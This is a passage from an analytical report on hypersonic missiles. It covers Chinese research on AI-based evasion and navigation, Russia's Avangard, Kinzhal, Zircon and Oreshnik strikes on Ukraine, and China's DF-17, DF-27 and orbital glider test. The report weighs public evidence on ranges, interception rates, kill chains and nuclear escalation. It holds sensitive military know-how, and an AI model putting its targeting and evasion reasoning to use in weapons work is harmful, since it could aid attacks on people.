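According to Osborn, the idea that Chinese gliders might use AI to dodge interceptors came from *Anti-Interception Guidance for Hypersonic Glide Vehicle* (2022), by researchers at two universities in Nanjing. They explain the weaknesses of three older methods. Modern interceptors may recognise a weaving path planned before launch. Flying around the defences requires knowing where they are, and there may be no gap between them. Calculating the best escape during the flight takes more computing power than the glider has on board.

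Researchers trained a neural network to steer a vehicle past interceptors and still reach a set point with enough speed to continue. Once trained, it could produce a command in milliseconds. Their simulation covered 200 km of flight, starting after the interceptors had locked on. It allowed movement only up, down and forwards, and assumed that both sides' vehicles carried out every steering command without error. In their summary, the researchers claim an improvement over standard versions of the same learning method, which doesn't show that the network outperforms an ordinary weaving manoeuvre.

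Osborn suggests that this research may be linked to a 2025 claim in the state-backed *Global Times* that China's DF-17 missile has "stronger defense penetrating capability", but doubts that the research has reached a working weapon. The passage Osborn quotes is weak evidence for a link, because it does not mention AI and dates the missile's first public appearance to 2019, three years before the Nanjing paper.

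Later Chinese methods are more sophisticated but have still been tested only in simulation. In *Contextual DRL empowered integrated guidance and evasion approach* (2026), from Beihang University in Beijing, the glider follows normal guidance until interceptors appear, then switches to learned evasion. *Collaborative penetration guidance strategy for hypersonic vehicles*, also from Beihang, covers several vehicles that have to control their flight times and avoid no-fly zones. Chinese military engineers have also tried, in a simulation at Mach 8, to get the same evasion from an older algorithm that needs less computing, according to the South China Morning Post's *Can China thwart US hypersonic missile defence systems with an old algorithm?*

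Chen had reported a much larger claim in October 2021. According to *China military researchers pinpoint AI for hypersonic weapons accuracy*, AI could make hypersonic weapons more than ten times as accurate by writing their software during flight. The human controllers would supposedly have no idea how the weapon would behave after launch.

The research behind it is almost certainly *Method for improving the precision of hypersonic vehicle inertial navigation system* (Xu, Xian and colleagues, 2022), since the journal and subject match and both scientists in Chen's story are among its authors. The paper describes a way to calibrate accelerometers. Early in the flight, while satellite navigation still works, a neural network learns how the accelerometer readings differ from the missile's true motion. What it has learned is then used to correct the readings, which reduces b in the drift formula.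 If b fell by a factor of ten, the 180-metre error would fall to 18 metres. That would be a valuable improvement, but the network does not choose a target or a route, and the evidence is again a simulation.

Despite its headline, Chen's *AI on its way to replacing humans in hypersonic weapon design* is about software that helps to analyse wind-tunnel experiments.

### Recognising the target

Onboard target recognition already exists in slower missiles. The American LRASM, a subsonic anti-ship missile, has been in service since 2018. Its maker, Lockheed Martin, says it can find and attack a particular ship within a group while relying less on GPS, data links and surveillance aircraft than older missiles do. It uses a radio receiver and an infrared camera.

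LRASM ranks at the highest level for onboard recognition, but not necessarily for machine learning. In 2014, Lockheed Martin and the Pentagon agency that began the project declined to tell The New York Times how the missile selects its target because the information was classified. The Pentagon regarded the missile as semi-autonomous.

A hypersonic missile would have much less time to examine its target. If the camera first picks out a ship from 20 km away, a missile flying at 300 metres per second has more than a minute to examine it, while one flying at Mach 5 has about 13 seconds.

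Chinese military researchers are working on this problem. Chen described a heat-seeking weapon in *Chinese scientists work on hypersonic missile that can hit moving car*, and Asia Times identified the source as a paper in the journal *Infrared and Laser Engineering*. The team had until 2025 to solve the guidance system's problems, but meeting that research deadline would not by itself have put a missile into service.

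### What stands in the way

Flight data are scarce because hypersonic flights are rare and short. Sandia Lab News reports that in one yearlong campaign, a new sounding rocket spent 85 seconds in conditions like those of a real glider, which Sandia called a revolutionary success. The laboratory is now developing SkyFox, a small glider that comes down by parachute so that researchers can fly it again. Sandia Lab News expects this to cut costs drastically. A company developing self-driving cars, by contrast, can collect huge numbers of labelled images from ordinary roads and, as McEntire points out, can tolerate more errors than a weapons designer can.

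Synthetic data can fill some of the gap, but a network trained on it may learn the simulator's mistakes. Sandia National Laboratories' *Autonomy for Hypersonics Mission Campaign* lists methods for generating such data as a research need, along with the mathematics to show that the resulting algorithms are robust.

Heat makes the sensors less reliable. At high enough speeds it breaks air molecules into charged particles, and the resulting plasma can block GPS signals, which machine learning cannot recover. A hot sensor window also emits infrared light, which can hide a faint target.

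The onboard computer must be small and light, use little power and survive the flight. In *High-efficiency Intelligent Computing System for Hypersonic Aircraft* (2025), Xu, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences propose smaller models, more efficient software and a mixture of specialised chips.

An enemy will also try to fool the software. TechRadar's *China claims its AI missile system can track F-22 and F-35* reports recognition rates above 90 per cent in laboratory tests and says flares failed to distract the system. That accuracy is less useful when there are many decoys. Suppose there is one real launcher among 19 dummies, and the software judges each object correctly 90 per cent of the time. It will probably flag the real launcher, but it will also flag about two dummies on average, so an object it flags has only about a one-in-three chance of being real.

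Finally, the software has to be certified as safe to use, but engineers cannot test it in every combination of speed, height, damage and sensor error. If a controller completes 5,000 simulated flights without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,700, but only for conditions like the simulated ones. After ten real flights without a failure, they could conclude only that the rate is probably below 26 per cent.

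Gaudet argues that standard autopilots have a version of this problem too. The mathematics that guarantees their stability assumes simpler aerodynamics than a hypersonic vehicle meets, so engineers already rely on large numbers of simulations before a flight. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) limits the learned controller through "shielding", a separate check that blocks commands that would take the vehicle outside safe limits. Gaudet proposes a compromise that keeps the standard autopilot and restricts how far the network can change its settings, so that engineers could certify it much as they do now. In the main test, though, that design achieved less than half the improvement of the fully learned controller.

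## Russia's Avangard, Kinzhal, Zircon and Oreshnik missiles

Russia has fired three of its four best-known hypersonic weapons, Kinzhal, Zircon and Oreshnik, at Ukraine, so evidence about them comes from combat as well as simulations and test flights. It has tested the fourth, the nuclear-armed Avangard, but has not used it in combat. Russian officials call all four hypersonic, but Avangard is a glide vehicle, Zircon has an air-breathing engine, and Kinzhal and Oreshnik are ballistic missiles. Oreshnik has an intermediate range, so it can cross Europe but not the Atlantic.

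*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), is the fullest public account of the force. It is based on satellite images, official statements and press reports. The table combines its findings with estimates from CSIS's *Oreshnik* and some Russian claims.

| Missile | Launcher | Reported range | Payload | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avangard | SS-19 missile in a silo | Intercontinental | One nuclear warhead | About 12 |
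| Kinzhal | MiG-31K aircraft | Up to 2,000 km, including the aircraft's flight | Conventional or nuclear | Not public |
| Zircon | Frigates and submarines | Over 1,000 km (Russian claim) | Conventional, possibly nuclear | Not public |
| Oreshnik | Truck | 3,500 to 5,470 km (US estimates) | Up to six warheads, conventional or nuclear | About 12 launchers |

### Avangard

The SS-19, which entered service in 1980, can carry six ordinary warheads but only one Avangard. The Congressional Research Service lists successful tests in 2016 and 2018, and Russia announced the first two missiles on duty in December 2019. Kristensen and colleagues now count 12, in two regiments at Dombarovsky. Russia reported the second regiment complete in December 2023, but construction was still under way in March 2026, so it may not be fully operational. The blog Russian strategic nuclear forces lists an "attempted"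 test launch from Dombarovsky, probably of Avangard, and the wording suggests that it failed.

President Putin presented Avangard in March 2018, together with the Poseidon drone and the Burevestnik cruise missile, and claimed a speed above Mach 20. He said that Russia had pursued gliders because the United States withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited each country's defences against long-range missiles. Russian leaders have long believed that American defences could one day stop a Russian retaliatory strike, and a glider can fly beneath interceptors that work only in space. The Pentagon's 2022 missile defence review stated that the United States relies on nuclear deterrence, not interceptors, to counter Russia's long-range missiles.

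Russia pays a high price for this insurance. The 12 SS-19s could carry 72 ordinary warheads in place of 12 gliders. Suppose that no defence can stop a glider, and that American defences stop a share x of ordinary warheads. The gliders then deliver more warheads only if

72 × (1 − x) < 12,

which means that the defence has to stop more than five in every six. The United States has a few dozen long-range interceptors, while Russia has about 892 warheads on its deployed land-based missiles, so no such defence exists today. The sum is a little unfair to Avangard, because the New START treaty capped Russia's deployed warheads until February 2026 and Russia could not have filled every place on every missile. Even so, Avangard makes sense mainly as a hedge against a far larger American defence.

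Some American analysts see Avangard as a first-strike weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argue that Russia could use it to hit critical targets quickly, even if the United States had no missile defences. Its speed is weak support for this view, because a ballistic warhead on a depressed trajectory would arrive at least as soon. Twelve Avangard warheads also could not destroy the roughly 400 missiles in American silos. They might destroy a few command posts or radars, but Russia already has hundreds of ballistic warheads that could do the same.

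Other analysts expect Russia to deploy too few gliders to add much to its force. Avangard accounts for less than 1 per cent of Russia's roughly 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, which supports their view. Russia could deploy more gliders if it fits them to the Sarmat, the heavy missile that should eventually replace the SS-19, but Sarmat is years late. Its test in May 2026 was the first known success since April 2022.

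Where Russia keeps Avangard may matter more for crisis stability than how it flies. The gliders sit in fixed silos at a known site, so Russia could retaliate with them only if they survived a first strike or if it launched them before the strike landed. Russia keeps its silo missiles ready to launch within minutes.

### Kinzhal and Zircon in combat

Kinzhal resembles the Iskander, a short-range ballistic missile that Russia fires from trucks. Putin claimed in 2018 that it flies at Mach 10 and can manoeuvre all the way to its target. A MiG-31K carrying a Kinzhal cannot also carry its usual air-to-air missiles, so it needs other fighters to protect it. Russia also plans to launch Kinzhal from the Tu-22M3 bomber, which would extend the combined range of aircraft and missile to a claimed 3,000 km.

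Russia is installing Zircon, a naval missile, on Admiral Gorshkov-class frigates and on Yasen submarines, beginning with the *Perm*, which joined the fleet in March 2025. According to Russian officials, the newer Yasen boats can fire several types of missile in one salvo from the same launchers. An opponent who saw a launch might therefore not know at first which missile was coming.

Russia said it first used Kinzhal in March 2022, against an underground arms depot in western Ukraine. In May 2023, Ukraine announced that an American-made Patriot battery had shot one down near Kyiv, and the Pentagon confirmed it. Later that month, Ukraine claimed to have shot down six in a single night, which Russia denied. Zircon's first known use was in an attack on Kyiv on 7 February 2024, after which Ukrainian forensic investigators identified its debris.

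Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, reported in August 2024 that Ukraine had intercepted 28 of 111 Kinzhals and two of six Zircons. These are one side's wartime figures and are now more than two years old, but they are enough to refute the claim that Kinzhals cannot be intercepted.

The national interception figures are less useful for judging how well Patriot works against the Kinzhal. A Patriot battery protects a small area, so the national rate of 25 per cent includes missiles that no capable battery was in a position to engage. The Zircon sample is too small to support any rate, because two interceptions out of six are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 4 and 78 per cent.

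The interceptions suggest that Kinzhal is slower than the claimed Mach 10 by the time it comes within Patriot's range. A missile that peaked at that speed would have lost some of it to air resistance on the way down.

### Oreshnik's three strikes

Oreshnik probably derives from the RS-26 Rubezh, which Russia shelved in 2018 to pay for Avangard. Western analysts think Russia removed a booster stage, which shortened the missile's range. Putin has spoken of Oreshnik's "hypersonic technology", but CSIS finds no evidence that it can carry a glide vehicle.

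Russia first struck with the Oreshnik on 21 November 2024, launching it from the Kapustin Yar test range at the Pivdenmash aerospace plant in Dnipro, about 800 km away. The missile released six warheads, each of which scattered six smaller projectiles. Ukrainian officials said none contained explosives. ACLED's *Ukraine war situation update* (2026) records damage to the plant and to a civilian care centre.

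The flight reportedly took 15 minutes, which is slow for 800 km. CSIS infers a lofted trajectory, in which the missile goes very high and comes down steeply. This fits the speed of 13,000 km/h (3.6 km/s) reported by FDD's Long War Journal (2026), since an object launched almost straight up at that speed would land about 14 minutes later. An ordinary ballistic missile could have produced both the flight time and the speed.

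Russia fired the second Oreshnik at the Lviv region in western Ukraine on the night of 8 January 2026. The barrage also included 242 drones, 22 cruise missiles and 13 other ballistic missiles, according to Ukrainian figures reported in *Russia's Oreshnik Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile Used In Large-Scale Attack On Ukraine* (Newdick, 2026). The Oreshnik's warheads again appeared to be inert. Moscow said it had hit an aircraft repair plant in response to a drone attack on one of Putin's residences. Ukraine and the United States say the drone attack did not happen.

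The third strike hit Bila Tserkva, south of Kyiv, on 24 May 2026. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal reported that a second Oreshnik came down in the Russian-occupied part of the Donetsk region. Putin later said that Russia had picked a target where it could "conveniently" look at the results, Radio Svoboda reported. In September, a member of the Russian parliament's defence committee threatened a fourth strike, according to *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times* (Mukhina, 2026).

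A conventionally armed Oreshnik seems to be a poor weapon for destroying targets. Starchak (2024), in *Russia’s Hypersonic Missile Attack on Ukraine Was an Attempt at Blackmail*, judged that the first strike had limited military value and was really meant to frighten Europeans. Newdick took much the same view of the second strike, which came days after a European agreement on security guarantees for Ukraine.

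Poor accuracy may be part of the reason. *Oreshnik Misses* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) describes a leaked letter from a Russian factory suggesting that a Soviet-era guidance fault makes the missile miss by tens of kilometres. If the letter is genuine and the fault is common, the Lviv strike was more dangerous than it looked, because an error of that size near the Polish border could land warheads in a NATO country.

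Nobody outside Russia knows how many Oreshniks exist. Britain's defence ministry estimated in January 2026 that Russia had only a handful. In June, OnAlert's *Oreshnik* (2026) reported the Institute for the Study of War's assessment that Russia may have used up its stock. But 24 Kanal reported in July 2026 that the missile that hit Bila Tserkva contained electronics made between 2023 and 2025, which suggests that production continues.

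In the table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*, Kristensen and colleagues assign 72 nuclear warheads to Oreshnik, equal to six for each of 12 launchers. This figure is not conclusive, as they describe all the table's numbers for shorter-range nuclear forces as highly uncertain.

### What Washington knew in November 2024

The first Oreshnik strike was a real-world test of warhead ambiguity, in which a defender cannot tell whether an incoming missile is nuclear or conventional. Russia launched a new type of missile, large enough to carry six nuclear warheads, in the same week that Putin signed a doctrine broadening the conditions for nuclear use. Ukrainian officials at first mistook the missile for an intercontinental one.

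In the days before the Oreshnik launch, American officials told Ukraine and other close allies that Moscow might fire an experimental missile of this kind, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia warned US 30 minutes before launching Oreshnik medium-range ballistic missile* (2024). Russia's nuclear risk reduction centre then sent a message to its American counterpart. The two countries set up these centres in the 1980s to exchange notices about missile launches and arms control. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said the message went out automatically 30 minutes before launch. The Pentagon confirmed that the notice came through this channel but would say only that it arrived "briefly" beforehand.

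It is not publicly known whether Russia told Washington that the warheads were conventional. When a reporter asked almost exactly this, Sabrina Singh, the Pentagon's deputy press secretary, only repeated the channel and timing of Russia's notification (Rev, *Pentagon Press Briefing for 11/21/24*, 2024). She also said that the United States had not changed its nuclear posture and had seen no change in Russia's. The U.S. Defense Department's *Russians Launch New Missile at Dnipro* (2024) quotes Singh describing the warhead as conventional, but only after it had landed.

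The notice probably helped, but it could not have proved what the missile carried, because a government planning a nuclear strike could send the same message. Washington also had other reasons to stay calm. It saw a single missile heading for Ukraine, and since 2022 Russia had been firing weapons that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, including Kinzhals. Kristensen and colleagues also see no sign that Russia normally keeps nuclear warheads on its shorter-range launchers, and American intelligence could have noticed warheads being moved out of storage. The case shows that two governments can manage warhead ambiguity when one gives notice and the other already expects the launch. A larger salvo fired towards a NATO country without notice would be much harder to interpret.

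It is unclear whether Washington can count on a warning next time. Peskov pointed out that Russia has no duty to announce launches of intermediate-range missiles, TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch* reports. He called the earlier warning automatic on one day and a "responsible move" two days later. An automatic warning would reveal little about Russian intentions, while Russia could choose not to repeat a voluntary one. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov called giving notice a "stabilising factor" and said that Russia was committed to it, according to DZRH's *Russia warns US against spiral of escalation*. But Newdick found analysts divided over whether Washington had received any notice of the January 2026 strike.

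American forecasts were not always right either. On 11 December 2024, a US official said that Russia might fire another Oreshnik in the "coming days" (Madhani, 2024, *Pentagon holds news briefing as U.S. warns Russia may use new missile*), but the next confirmed strike came almost 13 months later.

Russia might react less calmly if the positions were reversed. Its 2024 doctrine lists "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies as a condition for possible nuclear use. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the condition makes no exception for conventional warheads.

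### Oreshnik in Belarus

Belarus announced the Oreshnik's arrival in December 2025, and Russia's defence ministry released a video of the deployment on 30 December. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) describes how researchers had already found the likely site, a disused airfield called Krichev-6, five kilometres from the Russian border. They started with President Lukashenko's public hints about the location, then compared satellite images. Builders had cleared a small lumber mill in August and completely rebuilt the rail terminal.

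The rail terminal is the most important clue. Bases of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's intercontinental missiles, have such terminals, but Russian army units with Iskander missiles generally do not and collect nuclear warheads from separate depots if ordered to use them. If Russia stored nuclear warheads at Krichev-6 alongside the missiles, foreign intelligence agencies would lose the warning they now get from watching warheads leave a depot. By March 2026, Kristensen and colleagues had found no conclusive public evidence of nuclear weapons at Belarus's main suspected storage site, although Lukashenko has claimed that the country hosts "dozens" of them.

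Lukashenko has spoken of ten Oreshniks, which is probably more than Krichev-6 could hold. In September 2026, Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of the Russian brigade equipped with the missile were in Belarus (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*). In November, Belarus's foreign minister, Maxim Ryzhenkov, defended the deployment as a "forced measure" against militarisation in the European Union, the Russian state outlet Vesti reported (Mironov, 2026).

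The deployment adds little reach, because Oreshnik can already hit most European capitals from Russia, but it shortens the flight time. It also puts a possible nuclear launcher in an allied country that Russia's doctrine promises to defend with nuclear weapons if a conventional attack critically threatens it. A Ukrainian or NATO strike on Krichev-6 could therefore risk nuclear escalation even if the missiles there were conventionally armed.

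### Guidance and AI

Kristensen and colleagues, like CSIS, describe the boosters, ranges and warheads of these missiles without saying that any of the missiles uses AI. Neither set out to examine guidance software, so this is weak evidence that AI is absent. But Oreshnik's known strikes did not require AI, because the targets were fixed sites.

Wreckage could provide better evidence. After the Lviv strike, Ukraine's security service, the SSU (2026), recovered the missile's stabilisation and guidance unit, which it called the "brain". The unit's processors might show whether the missile could have run a neural network, although a capable chip would not prove that it did. The leaked factory letter describes a Soviet-era fault, which suggests much older technology.

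## China's DF-17, DF-27 and orbital glide weapon test

China has never fired a hypersonic missile in a war, so there is no wreckage to examine and no interception rate to calculate. Public knowledge comes from American intelligence estimates, parades, footage that China chose to broadcast and leaks about a flight in 2021. The fullest source is the Department of War's latest annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025). It states that China has "the world's leading hypersonic missile arsenal".

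### The DF-17 and DF-27

The DF-17 is a medium-range ballistic missile that carries a glide vehicle. China fielded it in 2020. The Pentagon puts its range at 1,500 to 2,000 km, which is enough to reach Taiwan, South Korea and American bases in Japan, but not Guam, about 3,000 km from the Chinese coast. At China's military parade in September 2025, the announcer placed the DF-17 among the conventional weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons At China's 2025 Victory Day Parade*. The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials have said the glider may be capable of "extreme maneuvers". The officials have not published flight data.

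The DF-17's ability to hit ships at sea is less certain. The Pentagon's 2024 report said that China might use it against "foreign military bases and fleets", but that could mean fleets in harbour, which are fixed targets. A chart in the 2025 report lists the DF-17 and the older DF-21 on one line marked "Land attack/Anti-ship", so it is unclear whether both missiles have both roles. Erickson (2025), in *China’s DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM*, concludes that the DF-17, DF-21, DF-26 and DF-27 families each include at least one anti-ship version.

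The DF-27 has a much longer range, and there is less evidence for it. Erickson traces how the Pentagon's description has changed. In 2021 and 2022, the Pentagon called it a "long-range" missile in development. The 2024 report said it might carry a glide vehicle, as well as conventional or nuclear warheads. The 2025 report lists it as a fielded conventional intercontinental missile for use against land targets and ships. If that is right, China is the first country publicly known to have deployed such a weapon. But California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* points out that the 2025 report mentions the DF-27 in only one chart, and China left the missile out of the parade.

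The chart gives the DF-27 a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km. In its 2022 report, the Pentagon took the same figures from Chinese writings about missiles of this class, so they may not be measurements of the DF-27 itself. From Harbin, in north-eastern China, a missile with a range of 5,000 km would fall just short of Anchorage in Alaska, while one with a range of 8,000 km could reach Hawaii or Seattle.

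### Missiles on parade

China also unveiled four anti-ship missiles at the parade, the YJ-15, YJ-17, YJ-19 and YJ-20. *Understanding the designs of China's newly unveiled hypersonic missiles* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, describes all but the YJ-15 as hypersonic and says that ship-based aircraft, surface ships and submarines can launch missiles in the group.

Outside analysts disagree about basic features of the YJ-17 and YJ-20. The Maritime Executive's *China is Set to Unveil a Full Set of New Hypersonic Missiles* gives the YJ-17 a speed of Mach 8 and a range of 750 miles (1,200 km), and says ships can launch it vertically. The Aviationist (2026) describes the YJ-17 as an air-launched ballistic missile that may release a glider. Asia Society's *China’s Victory Parade Flexes Military and Diplomatic Clout* counts the YJ-20 as a glide weapon too, while Sasmita (2026), in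 *China's YJ-20 hypersonic missile tilting Pacific's naval balance*, calls it an anti-ship ballistic missile. Sasmita reports that Chinese state television showed a YJ-20 leaving a ship's vertical launcher in July 2026. The footage is good evidence that a ship can fire the missile, but not that the missile can hit another ship.

Some of the published performance figures look doubtful. Defense One's *China's new missiles on parade* (2025) reports that the YJ-19 can exceed Mach 10 with a scramjet engine. That is too fast for jet-type fuels, and hydrogen, which works at higher speeds, is bulky and hard to store on a warship. The article also repeats a claim that the CJ-1000, a land-based cruise missile, could fly from Fujian province to Guam in 38 minutes. Over roughly 3,000 km, that is an average of 1.3 km/s, or about Mach 4.4, slightly below the usual threshold for a hypersonic weapon. Defense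 One warns that the parade was a "carefully calibrated influence operation".

The YJ-21, which China revealed earlier, has a bomber-launched version. The Pentagon calls it an anti-ship missile in the text of its report but lists it under land attack in the chart. The chart gives a reach of 4,000 to 5,500 km for an H-6 bomber carrying either the YJ-21 or a cruise missile. The bomber's flight accounts for about 3,500 km of that, which leaves 500 to 2,000 km for the missiles, and the chart does not list a separate range for each.

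The table summarises the evidence. It includes the DF-26, an older ballistic missile without a glide vehicle, because it has anti-ship and nuclear roles.

| Missile | Reported range | Payload | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-17 | 1,500 to 2,000 km | Conventional | High that it is in service, lower that it can hit moving ships |
| DF-26 | 3,000 to 4,000 km | Conventional or nuclear | High on both payloads, low on how many are nuclear |
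| DF-27 | 5,000 to 8,000 km | Conventional, possibly nuclear | Moderate that it is in service, low on a glider version |
| YJ-21 | 4,000 to 5,500 km with bomber | Probably conventional | High that it exists, low on its own range |
| YJ-17 | About 1,200 km | Probably conventional | Low on range and launch method |
| YJ-19 | About 1,440 km | Probably conventional | Moderate on the scramjet, low on speed |
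| YJ-20 | No firm public figure | Probably conventional | High that ships can launch it, low on whether it glides |
| CJ-1000 | About 3,000 km, if it can reach Guam | Conventional | Moderate on the scramjet, low on range |

### Around the world in 2021

On 27 July 2021, China launched a glide vehicle that travelled around the world and came down inside China. The War Zone's *More Details On China's Exotic Orbital Hypersonic Weapon Come To Light* quotes the Pentagon as saying that it flew about 40,000 km in more than 100 minutes. Its average speed was therefore at most about 6.7 km/s. A satellite in low orbit takes about 90 minutes to circle the Earth, so the glider probably spent most of the trip at orbital speed, then slowed in the atmosphere.

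The launcher was a Long March 2C, a rocket China also uses to launch satellites, according to the Financial Times account in The War Zone's *China Tested A Fractional Orbital Bombardment System That Uses A Hypersonic Glide*. China had not announced the launch, and the test reportedly surprised American officials. *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says* (Bugos, 2021) reports that the glider was probably not the one on the DF-17. CSIS's *China Tests Orbital Hypersonic Weapon* records a second hypersonic test on 13 August.

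The Soviet Union pioneered the fractional orbital bombardment system, in which a rocket puts a weapon into orbit and the weapon comes down before completing a full circuit. China's test used this kind of flight path and added a glider.

An orbital weapon is attractive because it can approach from an unexpected direction. The shortest route from central China to Washington is about 12,000 km long and passes close to the North Pole. American early-warning radars cover that approach. An orbital weapon could instead fly over Antarctica and approach the United States from the south, a journey of about 28,000 km. A north-facing radar would not detect it, and even a south-facing radar would give less than four minutes' warning of a weapon at an altitude of 200 km.

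But the southern detour takes about an hour at orbital speed, roughly twice as long as an ordinary missile takes over the Arctic. American satellites would also detect the heat of the launch, whichever way the rocket went. The launch might look like that of a satellite, so American officials could know for an hour that something was in orbit without knowing that it was a weapon.

China's foreign ministry denied testing a weapon and described a July launch as a "routine test of spacecraft" to verify that they could be reused. That description does not rule out a military purpose. Popular Science notes that a reusable vehicle could demonstrate the same flight path and weapon technology, and that the American Space Shuttle was a kind of hypersonic glider.

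The glider reportedly missed its target by about two dozen miles (nearly 40 km). That is remarkably close for a first flight around the world, but a weapon that missed by that much would be useless, because even a one-megaton warhead, far larger than most modern ones, destroys ordinary buildings only within about 10 km.

The strangest claim is that the glider released a projectile in flight. Arms Control Today's *Chinese Hypersonic Glider Said to Fire Projectile* (2022) mentions a possible connection with a new Chinese wind tunnel, whose builder said it could test "weapon separation and release" at Mach 4 to 8. The tunnel shows that Chinese engineers were interested in the problem, but it does not establish what happened in July, and a glider arriving from orbit would be moving much faster than Mach 8 for most of its descent.

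Analysts also disagree about how much the test mattered. *China's Hypersonic Weapons Tests Don't Have to be a Sputnick Moment*, a commentary from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, argues against treating it as a shock like the first Soviet satellite in 1957. In 2024 the Pentagon still said only that China was "probably" developing an orbital system, and there is no public evidence that China has deployed one.

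### Finding and hitting a moving ship

An aircraft carrier is a much harder target than an airfield, because it moves while the missile is on its way. China has to find the ship, identify it, keep track of it and send the missile an updated position. Military planners call these steps a kill chain, and the attack can fail if any one of them does. If each of the four steps works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works 66 per cent of the time.

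A carrier moving at 30 knots covers nearly a kilometre a minute. Suppose a satellite photographs the ship, analysts need 10 minutes to identify it and pass on its position, and the missile flies for 15 minutes. By then the carrier could be anywhere within 23 km of where it was photographed, an area of about 1,700 square kilometres. If the missile receives a new position two minutes before it arrives, it has to search only about 11 square kilometres.

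China has equipment for each step. The Department of War says China's over-the-horizon radars can probably detect ships between the first island chain, which runs south from Japan, and the second, which includes Guam. These radars bounce signals off the upper atmosphere, so they can detect ships beyond the horizon but give only a rough position. Chinese patrol ships and aircraft also collect radio signals and radar data.

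Satellites can then provide a closer look. The Pentagon counts more than 500 Chinese satellites capable of surveillance, including over 100 small Jilin-1 imaging satellites. The total is rough, because the Pentagon's report also gives 359 for January 2024 and 67 more launched that year, which makes 426. A satellite in low orbit keeps a ship in view for only minutes at a time, so China is also putting cameras in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same part of the ocean. Communications satellites can relay the ship's position to the launcher.

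China has become much better at detecting and tracking American forces. Writing about China's 2019 parade, CSIS noted that a limited ability to do this had held back the country's missiles. The Pentagon now thinks Chinese strikes would probably be effective out to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (2,800 to 3,700 km) from the mainland. This covers Guam but is well short of the DF-27's estimated range, so an anti-ship DF-27 might be able to fly much further than China can reliably direct it.

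The last step may be the hardest, because the missile has to receive the update and then find the ship with its own sensor. Erickson notes that manoeuvring missiles may slow down near the target to limit interference from plasma, and that slowing down makes them easier to intercept.

China has not had to do any of this against an enemy that jams its radars, attacks its satellites and sends out decoys. The quality of its equipment is also unknown. The Pentagon links corruption in procurement to faulty lids on missile silos. In March 2024 General He Weidong, one of China's most senior officers, publicly criticised poor equipment and false reports to the military leadership. A year later, General He was reportedly detained in a corruption investigation.

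### Where AI comes in

Chinese military writers give AI a large role in the early steps of this chain. Since 2021 they have described a "core operational concept" called multi-domain precision warfare. Networks of sensors would send data to a central command, and AI would help sort it, speed up decisions and find weak points in the American forces. Image-recognition software is well suited to picking out a carrier from thousands of specks in satellite images.

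The Pentagon reports that China is investing in and fielding satellite technologies, including automated detection and tracking from low orbit. It does not say how well this works or whether the software learns from data. Software that follows fixed rules can also detect a bright object on a dark sea, although telling a carrier from a large tanker is harder.

Faster analysis would help, but less than an update in flight. If software cut the identification time in the example above from ten minutes to one, the search area would shrink from 1,700 to about 700 square kilometres, which is still more than 60 times the area left after a late update.

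The 2024 Zhuhai air show gives some reason for caution about Chinese claims regarding AI in weapons. The Pentagon judged that the AI features on display were either hopes for the future or "modest present-day AI capabilities for narrow applications". Many of the unmanned systems that China advertised still needed people to enter fixed targets or steer them remotely. This judgement concerned drones and aircraft, so it is only indirect evidence about missiles. Chinese researchers have simulated learned guidance for gliders, but nothing public shows that the DF-17, the DF-27 or any of the YJ missiles uses AI.

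### Retaliation or an early strike

There are two main explanations for China's programme, and they fit different weapons. The first is that China wants to be sure it can retaliate. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts think China fears that American precision weapons could destroy much of its nuclear force and that missile defences could then stop the rest.

Suppose that China could aim 400 warheads at the United States and an American first strike destroyed nine in ten of them. America's few dozen long-range interceptors would make little difference against 400 warheads, but they might matter against the remaining 40. A glider that flew beneath the interceptors, or came from the south, would make Washington less confident that it could escape retaliation. In the threshold for striking first, this would raise America's F, what it would expect to lose by attacking,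 and so make an American first strike less attractive.

China's official policy fits this explanation. Liang's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (2026) reports that a government white paper of November 2025 promised to keep nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security" and repeated that China would never use nuclear weapons first. But the Pentagon expects China's stockpile to grow from just over 600 warheads to more than 1,000 by 2030, and thinks that Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to keep other countries out of a conventional war. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026) says that China may have abandoned its no-first-use policy, as some American officials assume, but that this is not necessarily the most likely interpretation.

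The second explanation is that China wants to strike American bases and carriers early in a war, most likely over Taiwan, before they can intervene. This fits the DF-17 and the anti-ship missiles much better. The Pentagon says China's "active defense" strategy includes pre-emptive action at the operational and tactical levels. Erickson also quotes a 2020 Chinese military textbook, which predicted that conventional missiles capable of "rapid global precision attacks" would become an important part of the major powers' forces.

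These shorter-range missiles have a less reassuring effect on the same threshold. If a first salvo could destroy American aircraft on their runways, China would suffer less from the response, so its F would fall. The United States would lose more by waiting, so its S would rise. Both countries would have a stronger reason to start fighting, even if neither intended to use nuclear weapons.

The orbital glider seems poorly suited to a large first strike. It takes about an hour to arrive, and a small force of them, like Russia's Avangards, could threaten only a few radars or command posts, where the lack of radar warning would matter most. In April 2026 Lieutenant General James Adams, head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that China was pursuing glide vehicles to support nuclear "coercion and deterrence" and to complicate American defences, according to The Washington Times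 (2026). That description fits either purpose.

### Missiles with two roles

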